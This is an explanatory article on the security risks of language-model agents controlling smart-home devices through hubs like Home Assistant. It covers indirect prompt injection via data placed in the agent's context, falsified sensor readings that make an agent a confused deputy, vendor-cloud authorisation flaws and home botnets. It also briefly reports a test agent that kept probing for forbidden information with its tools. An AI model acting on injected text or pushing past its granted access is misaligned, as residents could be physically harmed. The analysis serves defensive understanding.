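# Security risks when language model agents control insecure smart-home devices

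## What happens when a language model agent controls a home device?

In a smart home, lights, locks, heaters, cameras and other appliances contain small computers, report their condition over a network and accept commands from software. That software used to be a phone app, a timer, or a voice assistant that matched speech to a fixed list of commands. It can now also be a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to the text it receives. In May 2024, Home Assistant, free, open-source software that runs on a computer in the home, began letting language models read and control the devices connected to it.

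A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when it can pursue a user's request by calling tools, which are software functions that each have a name and a description. The model writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. A command that changes something physical, such as a lock or a heater, is an *actuation*. Some uses of a model in the home don't involve an agent. With Home Assistant's *AI task*, for example, an automation gives the model a single job, such as checking whether the doorbell camera's picture shows a delivery driver, and gets an answer back. The model has no tools in this case and can't control anything, although the automation may well act on a wrong answer.

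Two more pieces of software usually sit between the agent and the devices. A *hub* links the home's devices and offers one interface to all of them. A *connector* presents the hub's functions to the agent as tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that AI applications use to find and call tools.

As of late 2026, mass-market products include Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+, both voice assistants built on language models, and Samsung's SmartThings, a hub for devices from many makers. General-purpose assistants can also control home devices once a resident connects them. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the setup guide for its connector, includes instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, and coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. An assistant that runs in the cloud can reach the Home Assistant hub only if the resident makes the hub accessible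 from the internet. Hermes Agent, a personal agent from Nous Research, needs one long-lived access token, a kind of password for programs, to turn on both its device controls and its connection to the hub.

### From the bedroom sensor to the heater

A resident who says "make the bedroom warmer" has not named a device or a temperature, so the agent first has to look up the state of the room.

A resident's request may never reach the language model. Home Assistant has a built-in assistant, Assist, which uses no AI and works from a predetermined list of commands. By default, Assist tries each request first, and the model gets only those Assist cannot understand, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). Residents can also define their own trigger sentences. *Ollama*, Home Assistant's guide to running a model on a computer in the home, explains that when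 a request matches a trigger, the trigger answers it and the model does not receive it.

If this request reaches the model, the model needs data from the thermostat on the bedroom wall. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature, and the firmware, the program built into the device, sends out a reading such as 17.5 °C with a device name and perhaps an error code. Anyone who controls the firmware can change that reading. Unless the room has a second sensor, nothing further along can check the reading against the actual air temperature.

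The reading reaches the hub either over the home's own network or through the *vendor cloud*, the manufacturer's servers. *2026.10*, Home Assistant's October release notes (Frenck, 2026), gives examples of both. SolarEdge solar inverters can now report directly over the local network every few seconds, without an account, and they keep reporting when the internet connection is down. Willow's plant sensors send readings to Willow's cloud, where Home Assistant collects them. On the local route, another machine in the house might interfere with the reading. On the cloud route, the manufacturer can change it, as can anyone who gets into the manufacturer's servers or the resident's account, and the hub has no independent copy to check against. Encryption protects the reading in transit but doesn't ensure that it was true when it was sent. Protection in transit can also be incomplete. One October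 patch made the hub skip certificate verification for video streams from UniFi Protect cameras, so it accepts the encrypted stream without confirming which machine is sending it.

At the hub, code called an integration, generally one per brand or protocol, turns the message into an *entity*, a single readable or controllable item such as a lamp or a temperature sensor. Home Assistant's *REST API* describes an entity's record as holding an identifier, a state, the time of the last change and attributes, including a human-readable name. How thoroughly the message is checked depends on who wrote the integration. Until October, the integration for OpenEVSE car chargers passed on the charger's raw status text. It now reports one of a fixed set of states, which makes unexpected text much less likely.

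People other than device makers can also write to these records. *2026.11* (Nijhof, 2026), the same developer's notes for November, introduced a Marketplace of integrations written by the community. Administrators see a notice that the project has not tested or audited this code, and that it runs inside Home Assistant. A program with an access token can also write to the records, because one REST API function changes the hub's stored state for a device without contacting the device. The record can then show an open window as closed, and an agent that reads the record has no way to detect the error.

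The connector now puts the record into the model's *context*, the text from which the model works out its next words. Civic's *Home Assistant*, a vendor's guide to its own connector, lists a tool for this called GetLiveContext, which fetches the current state of devices, sensors or whole areas. The main filter at this step is the resident's list of exposed entities, which are those that voice assistants can access. The list determines which entities are included but does not check the text they contain. Its length also affects accuracy. For models run at home, Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities and warns that smaller models make more mistakes. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, integrations can also add their own tools and accompanying instructions to the context, so an integration's developer can give the model directions as well as data.

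With 17.5 °C in its context, the model might call HassClimateSetTemperature, another tool that Civic lists, with a target of 20 °C. Home Assistant then converts the model's arguments and validates them against a schema, which defines the values the tool accepts. This check rejects a missing or malformed temperature, but it cannot detect whether the 20 came from the resident's wish or from something else the model had read.

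Developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. An unlabelled tool is treated as the least safe kind, one that can make destructive changes and reach outside the hub. These labels serve mostly as guidance to the model about when to call the tool. User approval may be a firmer check. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool from Home Assistant, unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

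The hub then sends the command to the thermostat, locally or through the cloud, and the heater probably comes on. If the hub instead heats the bedroom with an air conditioner controlled by infrared, it records the command it sent but gets no confirmation, because infrared control is one-way. Any result goes into the model's context, and the model may then call another tool. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows ten such rounds per request, so a four-word request can lead to several readings and commands.

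### One context for instructions and data

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as text in one context, which includes the developer's instructions, the resident's request, the tool descriptions and everything the tools return. Developers train models to give some of this text more authority than the rest, but a model has no reliable way to distinguish an order from the resident from a sentence that merely looks like one. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or a conversation with it, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Even harmless data can contain text phrased as a command. For example, Home Assistant's sample calendar data includes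 a birthday party with the note "Don't forget to bring balloons". A person sees at once that the note is for the guests, but a model has to infer this from the surrounding text, and it has to judge every name, log entry and message it reads correctly in the same way.

### Two ways into Home Assistant

The damage a wrong inference can do depends on the agent's tools. Home Assistant offers developers two quite different APIs for building them. The Assist API, which it opened to models in 2024, works through intents, or named requests with fixed fields, such as "set a timer" with a number of seconds. The REST API is the general interface that programs use to communicate with the hub over HTTP.

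| | Assist API | REST API |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent can read | Exposed entities | Entity states and their history, the activity and error logs, camera images, calendars, the home's coordinates |
| What it can change | Exposed entities, through intents | Devices, through the services of the hub's integrations; also the hub's stored states |
| Administrative tasks | None | Some, such as checking the configuration |
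| What it needs | An account, not necessarily an administrator's | An access token |

The entries in both columns depend on how the home is set up. Residents can widen the Assist route. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that a script (a saved list of steps) becomes a tool once they expose it. A script that opens the garage would let the model open it even if the resident never exposed the door itself. On the REST side, access depends on the account behind the token. Since October 2026, only administrators can directly publish messages over MQTT, a messaging system that many home devices use, though the home's automations can still do so on their own.

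Christopher Terrazas and Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University wanted agents that could help repair a home as well as run it, for example by recovering a failed automation or responding to a power cut. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), they rejected the Assist API because its scope was very limited and excluded all administrative work. They instead wrote their own tools on top of the REST API to give the agents "greater autonomy".

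The agent had limited access. It used a temporary token that a user could revoke at any time from the settings page, and it had no tools for the part of Home Assistant that manages the operating system and network configuration. The test home combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a smart light, and contained nothing critical.

The researchers tried to reach the forbidden part through the agent and failed because none of its tools gave access to it. The model's own restraint contributed little, since the agent kept trying to get the information with the tools it did have. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also argue that hand-written tools limit the harm from prompt injection. This is plausible, but they report no trial with injected text, and their setup had no locks or heaters, so it provides little evidence about the consequences of a mistake.

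A resident can now give an agent this kind of access without writing any code. Home Assistant's MCP connector has two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" corresponds to the Assist API and is limited to exposed entities. The other set, named "Home Assistant", can read all entities, logs and history, and perform any action the hub supports. Only administrators can use this broader set. It does not work from voice satellites, the small microphone-and-speaker units placed around the house, so someone shouting at a satellite through an open window cannot use it.

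Frenck announced in October that a resident could turn the connector on with one click, and that new setups would by default expose every set of tools, including any that integrations add later, but only to administrator accounts. In homes wired with KNX, a building-automation standard, the KNX integration adds one such set, which lets the model read and write values directly on the wiring that links the devices. The broad set is also growing. *2026.12*, the December notes (Nijhof, 2026), introduced an AI assistant that helps set up the home, along with new tools that can add integrations and reorganise devices and areas.

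Requiring an administrator account keeps out guests and children, but it does much less to restrict the administrator's own agent, which connects through the administrator's login. To restrict that agent, Home Assistant provides a read-only setting, off by default, that leaves the agent only the tools marked as making no changes. The setting applies to the connector's main address, but not to the separate address for each set of tools. If a resident turns on read-only and then pastes one of those separate addresses into an AI app, the agent can still make changes.

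## How insecure are the devices that agents are connected to?

Restricting an agent's tools does not fix security flaws in the devices it reads from and controls. Many home devices have known flaws, and criminals already control millions of cheap ones, most of them television boxes. The risk for a particular lock, camera or thermostat is much harder to estimate, because the largest counts are of flaws and attempted attacks rather than successful ones.

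### Twenty-nine attacks a day

The best-known figures come from Bitdefender, a security company, and NETGEAR, which makes home routers. Their security software runs on the router, where it monitors the home's traffic and checks devices for known flaws. Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025) covers 6.1 million homes in the United States, Europe and Australia over the first nine months of 2025. (IoT, the Internet of Things, refers to everyday devices with a network connection.) The average home had 22 connected devices, including phones and computers, and faced 29 attacks a day. The previous year's average was 10 attacks a day, according to Bitdefender's press release, *Average Household Faces 29 IoT Attacks Per Day as Device Adoption Surges* (2025).

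Almost 94% of the recorded events were port scans, in which a program contacts a machine to see which of its services respond. Such programs work through the internet's addresses around the clock, and Bitdefender calls this "ambient hostility" rather than targeted malice. If the 29 daily attacks divide in the same way, fewer than two a day were anything other than port scans. Another 1.35% of events were passwords that something in the home had sent without encryption, which aren't attacks either. A further 0.12% did point to real break-ins, since they came from infected devices trying to contact whoever controlled them, but Bitdefender doesn't give the number of homes involved.

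The report's numbers are also inconsistent. Dividing its 13.6 billion attacks by 6.1 million homes and 273 days gives about 8 attacks per home per day, but the report gives an average of 29. Its 58 million devices come to between nine and ten per home, but it gives an average of 22. The published averages may cover only some of the homes, but Bitdefender doesn't explain the difference. The report also describes another headline figure, 4.6 billion, first as vulnerabilities and then, in a footnote on the same page, as blocked attempts to exploit them. These are different because a device can have a vulnerability for years without anyone trying to exploit it.

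A new edition appeared in October 2026. *Smart TVs top connected home security risks, report finds* (Sugue, 2026) and *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (Pogorelec, 2026) give its main results.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 6.1 million | 10.4 million |
| Connected devices per home | 22 | 24 |
| Security events, January to September | 13.6 billion | 5.4 billion |
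| Events per home per day (by division) | about 8 | about 2 |
| Port scans, as a share of events | 94% | 90% |
| Largest shares of vulnerabilities | Streaming devices 26%, TVs 21%, cameras 9% | TVs 23%, smart plugs 22%, network storage 22% |

Neither the apparent fall in attacks on the average home, of about three quarters in a year, nor the reported rise from 10 to 29 is good evidence of a trend. The fall assumes that both editions counted events in the same way, and a change in what the software counts is at least as likely an explanation. The same doubt applies to the rise. Between the two editions that reported it, the sample grew from 3.8 million homes to 6.1 million, while the average home gained only one device, going by the 2024 figures in HiddenWires' *Report suggests TVs are more vulnerable to cyber-attack than other smart devices*.

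Excluding port scans, password guessing accounted for most of the remaining events in 2026, with 466.6 million. About 455 million of these targeted Remote Desktop Protocol, which people mostly use to access Windows computers remotely, so they have little to do with heaters or cameras. Without the scans and the guessing, about 66 million events remain, or roughly six per home in nine months. As Pogorelec points out, the count includes attempts that the router stopped, and it does not measure how many households had an intruder.

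Both companies sell protection against the attacks they count, so high figures help their sales. The 2025 report ends by recommending NETGEAR Armor, the subscription that supplied much of its data, and NETGEAR cited the earlier figure of 10 attacks a day when it announced a new version of Armor. The homes also belong to people who own particular routers, so they aren't a random sample. These issues don't make the counts false, but the term "29 attacks" overstates the danger because most of the events are unanswered probes.

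### Where the known flaws are

The vulnerability figures are more relevant to an agent because they describe the devices themselves. In the 2026 edition, each observation links a device in a home to a publicly known flaw, and the table shows each device type's share of those observations. Le Monde Informatique's *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (2026) warns that these shares are not the chance that a given television is compromised. HiddenWires, for example, misreported the 2024 figure for smart TVs as "a 31% chance".

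The total is also uncertain, since Le Monde Informatique gives 6.2 billion observations and Sugue gives 1.2 billion. The smaller number is probably right, because smart plugs accounted for 266.7 million observations, or 22.4% of the total, which implies a total of about 1.2 billion.

A type of device can account for a large share of vulnerabilities simply because homes contain many of them. In 2025, streaming devices made up 7.3% of connected devices but had 25.9% of the vulnerabilities, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio was about 2.5 for cameras and about 2.3 for TVs. All three types had more vulnerabilities per device than average, although one old device with many unpatched flaws can raise the count considerably.

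The ranking isn't stable, however. Network storage devices (small home servers for files and backups) rose from 1.5% of vulnerabilities in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while streaming devices fell from first place to below third. Households don't replace their equipment that quickly, so the companies have probably changed how they detect flaws or classify devices. Ranking devices by attacks gives a different order. In data from the security company Zscaler, routers and cameras together drew more than 93% of the targeted attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). This doesn't contradict the Bitdefender figures, because attackers may prefer a camera they can reach from the internet to a television that has more flaws but isn't reachable.

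Nearly all the observations, 99.97% in 2026, concern flaws with a CVE, the public identifier of a disclosed software vulnerability. Software that compares devices with a catalogue of known flaws would produce this result, because it has little chance of noticing a flaw that nobody has reported. The share therefore doesn't show that attackers almost always exploit known flaws, although the 2025 press release presented a similar figure as evidence of this.

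The software may also find flaws that don't matter much. Bitdefender lists three leading CVEs in device firmware for 2025, all in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system that many devices run. One affects the driver for a family of network cards built for servers, which a smart plug is very unlikely to contain. This suggests the software inferred the flaw from the version of Linux, without checking whether the device uses the faulty code. All three have a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, the most common score in the data. Kernel flaws with that score typically help only an attacker who can already run a program on the device.

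The flaws that would let an attacker falsify a thermostat's reading are mainly those that give control of the device. In the 2026 edition, 3.8% of flaws were labelled as code execution and 5.3% as raising an attacker's privileges. Another 54% were overflows, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved. An overflow may only crash the device, or it may let an attacker take it over, so the share of flaws that give control is somewhere between about 9% and 63%.

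There is little data on the devices that give an agent physical power. Bitdefender's 2025 breakdown puts 1.57% of vulnerabilities in home automation but has no separate figures for locks, heaters or thermostats. The share could be low because such devices are well built or because few homes have them. Other evidence comes from individual cases. In late 2024, Bitdefender's researchers found tens of thousands of solar inverters that outsiders could reach online because of firmware flaws. In June 2025, an Italian court convicted five men of distributing thousands of hours of footage from surveillance cameras, some of them in private homes. According to Bitdefender, the men had simply searched the internet for cameras that were open to anyone.

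### Scans from inside the home

University researchers have measured home devices less often, but they explain their methods more fully. *All Things Considered* (Kumar et al., 2019) used scans that residents started themselves with a tool from the antivirus company Avast. The scans covered 83 million devices in 16 million homes and tested for weak passwords and known flaws. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link home routers in North America had a guessable password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. These figures are old, but such wide regional variation within a single brand is a reason not to apply one average to every home.

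*In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish and colleagues, 2023), a study presented at the Internet Measurement Conference, recorded the local traffic of a smart-home laboratory and examined the phone apps that go with such devices. It found that some devices exposed sensitive details to the rest of the network, and that some apps collected those details and sent them to outside servers. Pogorelec reports that the 2026 Bitdefender report cites an investigation by the technology channel Gamers Nexus, which found that LG televisions also collect details of other devices on the local network.

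Devices are this open with their neighbours because their makers often assume that anything on the home network belongs there.

### How Kimwolf got behind the router

A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. It normally lets traffic in from the internet only in reply to a connection that a device in the home opened. A stranger on the internet therefore can't contact a television directly, so an insecure setting on it seems harmless.

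In the second half of 2025, the operators of Kimwolf got around this protection in a very large number of homes. Kimwolf is a *botnet*, a collection of infected devices controlled by one group of criminals. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by Synthient, a small company that tracks botnets, traces Kimwolf's growth to two weaknesses that were far worse together.

One weakness was in *residential proxies*. A residential proxy company rents out households' internet connections so that its customers' traffic appears to come from ordinary homes. It does this through software on a phone, computer or TV box in the home, sometimes hidden in a free app. The software opens an outgoing connection, which the router allows, and the customers' requests come back along it. The proxy companies should refuse any request for a private address, but at many of the largest ones customers could bypass the filter.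 A paying customer could then reach other devices in a stranger's house, and the router would not block the requests because they came from inside the home.

The other weakness was in the devices the operators found there. Android Debug Bridge is a diagnostic service that gives full control of an Android device, and manufacturers are meant to use it only while building and testing. Many unofficial Android TV boxes, sold under little-known brands and often advertised as a way to watch pay TV for free, ship with the service switched on and no password. Anyone who can reach such a box can install software on it. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reports that some digital photo frames have the same problem.

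Krebs and Synthient make slightly different claims about this service. Krebs writes that two thirds of the devices infected with Kimwolf were TV boxes without any authentication. Synthient's figure of 67% is for the Android devices it examined in the network of IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company that was the operators' main route into homes. Synthient found about six million internet addresses with vulnerable devices behind them and reports that a device joining IPIDEA's network would be infected within minutes.

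Synthient estimates that Kimwolf includes more than two million devices, and XLab, a Chinese security company, estimated at least 1.8 million. It is reassuring that the two estimates are close, because the devices are hard to count. People switch their boxes off at night, and internet providers keep changing homes' IP addresses, so Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from roughly two million devices. The largest concentrations were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are all outside the regions that Bitdefender's 2025 report covers.

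Krebs on Security illustrates the route with a scenario in which a guest joins the household's Wi-Fi with a phone on which an app has secretly installed proxy software. The software makes the home's internet address available to rent, and Kimwolf's operators use it to search the home network for open devices. By the time the guest leaves, the photo frame and the TV box are infected, although the resident has installed nothing and changed no router settings.

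The operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic, sell proxy connections and earn fees for installing other companies' software. Synthient describes no interference with locks, heaters or hubs. But an infected TV box is on the same network as the resident's other devices, so it can try to contact the hub, the thermostat and the cameras, even if no one has connected the box to an agent.

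Synthient warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025, and IPIDEA had fixed the flaw by 28 December. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* that an arrest followed in May. Kimwolf survived, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found a new version in February that gave infected boxes backup ways to find their controllers after a seizure.

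By November, Kimwolf had split into much smaller pieces. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) attributes much of this to the proxy companies' repairs. Those repairs closed one way into the home but didn't change the TV boxes themselves, so an attacker who controls another machine on the same network can still run commands on any box with an open debugging service.

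### Boxes that arrive infected

Some devices are compromised by the time their owners finish setting them up. The operators of BadBox 2.0, another botnet made up largely of Android TV boxes, put their software on devices before sale or hid it in apps that buyers had to download during set-up. The FBI warned the public about BadBox 2.0 in June 2025. A month later Google sued 25 unidentified people over the botnet and put its size at more than ten million devices, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounts. Bitdefender's report that October put it at only "more than a million". BadBox 2.0 was discovered after the original BadBox network was disrupted in 2024.

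Kimwolf's operators may also have had access to this network. A former associate gave Krebs a screenshot that appears to show one of them logged in to BadBox 2.0's control panel. The associate also said this access would have let them install Kimwolf directly on BadBox devices, regardless of what the proxy companies had fixed. Krebs found independent links between the email addresses in the screenshot and known BadBox websites, which makes the screenshot more credible but doesn't confirm what the operators could do with the access.

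In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of web domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that security firms had tied to a botnet of at least two million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). In November, Google and its partners broke up a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that a manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, had deliberately supplied the malicious software and sold criminals access to the boxes. Krebs notes that the same software turned up in karaoke machines and remote healthcare devices. These botnets' totals can't be added together, because one box may belong to several.

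Buying from established brands avoids most of this, but free apps on ordinary smart TVs can still include proxy software that starts once the user accepts the terms. Pogorelec describes this practice based on the 2026 Bitdefender report, which cites the security firm Spur. Such a TV has no infection to detect, and its owner depends on the proxy company to keep its customers from reaching other devices on the home network. Many proxy companies were failing to do that as recently as December 2025.

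### One compromised device among 22

None of these counts gives the chance that a given device is compromised, but a simple calculation shows how small chances add up across a home. Suppose that each of 22 devices has a 1% chance of being compromised. Each then has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 22 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 22 times:

Chance of at least one compromised device = 1 − 0.99^22 ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

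With a chance of 0.1% per device, the result is 1 − 0.999^22, or about 2%. Both the 1% and the 0.1% are assumed for illustration. The 22 is Bitdefender's average, and about a third of those devices are phones, tablets and computers. Using the 2026 edition's figure of 24 devices raises the results slightly, to 21% and 2.4%.

The calculation assumes that every device is equally likely to be compromised, which is wrong for a home with an unofficial TV box. If that box has a 50% chance of arriving infected and the other 21 devices have a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one compromised device is 51%, nearly all of it from the box. Removing the box would reduce the risk far more than small improvements to the other devices.

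Multiplying the chances also assumes that the devices are *independent*, meaning that the chance of one being compromised is the same whether or not the others are. This assumption fails for Kimwolf. In Krebs's scenario, the photo frame and the TV box become infected together because the same phone exposed both. Devices of one make may also share a flaw, a vendor cloud or a password.

The 20% figure assumes that devices are compromised independently. If compromises tend to occur together, the same 1% chance per device gives a lower figure. In the extreme case, where all 22 devices are compromised together or not at all, the chance of at least one compromised device is only 1%, but an affected home has 22 of them, compared with usually one under independence. Real homes fall somewhere between these cases. One compromised device also raises the chance for others, since an attacker inside the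 network can easily target a photo frame that the router had protected.

This clustering makes it less reliable for an agent to check one sensor against another. A second temperature sensor can expose a false reading from the first only if the attacker doesn't control both, and two sensors of the same make on the same network are more likely than most pairs to be compromised together.

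## What can an attacker gain through a weak device, vendor cloud or connector?

An agent is exposed to the weaknesses of whatever it relies on, even when nobody tries to trick the model with words. A vendor's server may let a stranger watch through the resident's camera. A thermostat may report the wrong temperature, or a lock may confirm a command it never carried out. An infected television box may be able to reach the hub or the connector that supplies the agent's tools.

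### One token, about 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers (Fortune, 2026). When he connected with his own vacuum's token, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The case became public in February 2026.

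DJI's vacuums exchange messages with the vendor cloud through a *broker*, a server that receives messages from devices and passes them to the programs that request them. A broker has to establish who a client is (*authentication*) and what that client may do (*authorisation*). DJI's broker authenticated Azdoufal correctly, because his token was genuine. But according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that drew on reporting by The Verge, the broker had no rules about which devices' messages each client could receive. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) formally describes the missing check. A permission pairs an action with the resource it applies to, and the broker should look up that pair before it passes a message on. Azdoufal's token should have let him read the camera on his own vacuum but not on anyone else's.

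The servers exposed live camera pictures, microphone audio, cleaning routes, serial numbers and floor plans. DroneDJ (2026) adds the homes' IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where a home is. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI's portable battery stations used the same servers and showed up too. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic, but encryption doesn't protect the contents once the server sends them to the wrong client.

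It is less clear how far Azdoufal could control the vacuums. DroneXL describes a flaw that let him read data without restriction, but also writes that the vacuums responded to him as their operator. Fortune reports that he could activate microphones, which would normally require sending a command. DJI called the flaw a "backend validation issue", which is consistent with either read-only access or control.

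DJI fixed the flaw on its servers with two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February. Owners couldn't have prevented the exposure themselves, since a stronger Wi-Fi password has no effect on the vendor's broker. The first patch did not reach all of DJI's servers. After a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the problem, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own, were still sending live data.

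DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and that it saw no evidence that user data had been misused. Only DJI has the server records that could confirm this. DJI also says its updates "fully resolve the issue", but the statement does not mention two further flaws that Azdoufal had described to The Verge. One let owners view their own camera stream without entering the security code. The Verge withheld details of the other, more serious flaw while DJI worked on a fix.

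A home agent that works through a vendor cloud uses a token much like Azdoufal's. Until a flaw like this is fixed, strangers with valid tokens can look into the agent's home, and the agent can use its own token to access their devices. If the agent asks the cloud for "the vacuum" and gets a list of thousands, it could start one in another country. Because of this *over-privilege* (holding more permissions than a task needs), an ordinary mistake can affect people who never installed the agent.

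### The same missing check elsewhere

Three months later, Azdoufal reported similar flaws at Meari Technology, whose hardware, apps and cloud support more than 300 camera brands. The flaws affected more than a million cameras and baby monitors, according to *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026). Galaxus, an online retailer that also publishes technology news, reports that Meari did not tie access to a specific device, and that a key stored in its Android app gave access to every device. Meari at first ignored Azdoufal's messages, but has since fixed the flaws and paid him €24,000. A household that buys two brands of camera to avoid depending on one company may still have both connected to the same cloud.

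*Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) found that most of the vendor clouds it examined did not strictly check commands from devices and trusted any device that connected. Samsung's SmartThings was an exception, because it required the user's credentials each time a device logged in. The paper recommended that the device and the cloud both record which account owns the device and check requests against that record.

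Stolen credentials can also give an attacker more access than a resident expects. Home Assistant's *Security*, the project's page on reporting flaws, rules out reports about logged-in users who gain extra privileges, because the project assumes that every logged-in user has the same access as the owner. Only administrators are meant to use the connector's broadest set of tools, but the project does not promise to stop other users from gaining administrator privileges. Residents would therefore be wise to treat a leaked token for a child's account as seriously as one for their own.

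Some devices expose credentials. ESPHome is firmware that hobbyists put on home-made sensors and switches. *CVE-2026-71260* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in ESPHome's built-in web server. The server masked a stored password in one field of its reply but included it in full in another. The flaw is rated 6.5 out of 10 for severity.

### Readings that aren't true

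A cloud that trusts any device that connects will also accept readings from an impostor. The most thorough recent work on impostor devices concerns Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together. Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung all support it. Matter encrypts messages end to end and checks that each new device comes from a certified maker, but it doesn't require the same proof from a *controller*, the hub that manages the devices.

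*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) identifies seven flaws in the Matter smart-home standard, three in its design and four in its reference software. The software flaws also appeared in commercial products. In a simulated smart home with commercial devices and development boards, an attacker with brief physical access could copy a device's credentials to their own hidden device, which could then send false sensor data and commands after the attacker had left. Encryption doesn't stop this, because the hidden device has real credentials.

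The attack takes skill and time alone with the equipment. Nino and colleagues picture the attacker as a controlling partner, a landlord, a short-term guest or someone posing as a repair worker, so the attack threatens particular households and could not spread like Kimwolf. They propose four kinds of countermeasure and argue that Matter can adopt them all and remain an open standard.

A false reading can also come from a resident's phone. Home Assistant's phone app reports the phone's location, which many homes use to decide whether anyone is in. Before version 2026.5.3 of the Android app, another app on the same phone could supply a false location (CVE-2026-54318, severity 7.1). ThreatCluster's *High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Home Assistant Exposed* (2026), a summary on a security-news site, notes that this could set off automations such as unlocking a door. In July, Home Assistant also disclosed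 a flaw in how its phone apps handled tags, the stickers and codes that residents scan to start an automation. The apps had passed on scans without asking the user to confirm, so an untrusted source could start the automation silently. Updates to both apps fixed this.

Defences built for home agents don't necessarily cover false readings. *AegisMCP* (2025) presents a detector for homes where an agent works through MCP. It monitors the agent for misuse, such as unlocking a door after hours or streaming from a camera unnoticed. Its threat model assumes that "Device firmware is benign", which excludes a hacked thermostat. The detector might still flag an odd unlocking caused by a false reading, but it would be much less likely to flag a heater that came on because the thermostat falsely reported a cold room.

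### A heating rule and an agent get the same false reading

Suppose a bedroom is at 21 °C and a hacked thermostat reports 9 °C. The home has a fixed rule that turns the heater on below 18 °C and off above 20 °C. The rule turns the heater on and leaves it on for as long as the thermostat reports 9 °C. With a falsely high reading, the attacker could instead keep the heater off in winter. The room could overheat in the first case and pipes could freeze in the second, but the attacker can only switch this one heater.

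Now suppose that an agent gets the reading, and that its tools control six devices with two states each: the heater, an air conditioner, a window, a blind, the garage door and the front-door lock. If the other five devices stay as they are, the rule can produce two arrangements of the home. The agent can produce

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2^6 = 64,

and in half of them the front door is unlocked.

The tools allow all 64 of these arrangements, but most are very unlikely to follow from a temperature reading. At 9 °C, the model will probably turn on the heater, as the rule does, and may also close the window. If the reading is falsely high, the model may open the window to cool the room, which no reading could make the rule do.

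An agent may also handle a false reading better than the rule does. It could compare the reading with a second sensor, notice that a bedroom can't cool by 12 degrees in a minute, or ask the resident. A rule makes such checks only if someone wrote them into it. *SmartBench* (2026) tests a related skill, how well language models deal with abnormal device states in smart homes. But a false reading can look normal, such as 9 °C in an unheated bedroom in January.

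The attacker can predict exactly what the rule will do, but a model may respond differently to the same reading on different days. The agent is therefore a less dependable tool for the attacker, but the resident also can't list in advance everything a faulty thermostat might cause, which is easy to do for the rule.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an analysis of threats to robots controlled by language models, identifies the same weakness on a larger scale. Fabricated sensor readings can enter the text the model uses to plan. The software that carries out the plan may then pass it to the robot without checking speeds or routes against safe limits. In a home, ordinary software could enforce a similar limit, such as a maximum target temperature, regardless of what the thermostat reported or the model concluded.

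### The confused deputy

In the window example, the attacker controls a thermostat but has no permission to open anything. The agent has that permission and opens the window because of what the thermostat reported. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its authority gets it to act on their behalf. The heating rule is also a confused deputy, but its authority covers only one heater.

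A confused deputy is hard to detect because every individual check can succeed. The hub correctly finds that the agent is allowed to open the window. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into the window's motor, and the hub's log shows a permitted command from a permitted program.

*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* defines a device's integrity as compromised when an attacker can influence its behaviour, even if another device relays the attacker's messages. If an agent counts as such a relay, a smart window is compromised as soon as an attacker can use a hacked thermostat to make the agent move it. To prevent this, the hub would have to track which data led to each command. This is fairly simple for a rule with one input but much harder for a model that has read twenty entities, a calendar and a request before issuing the command.

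### Commands that never arrive

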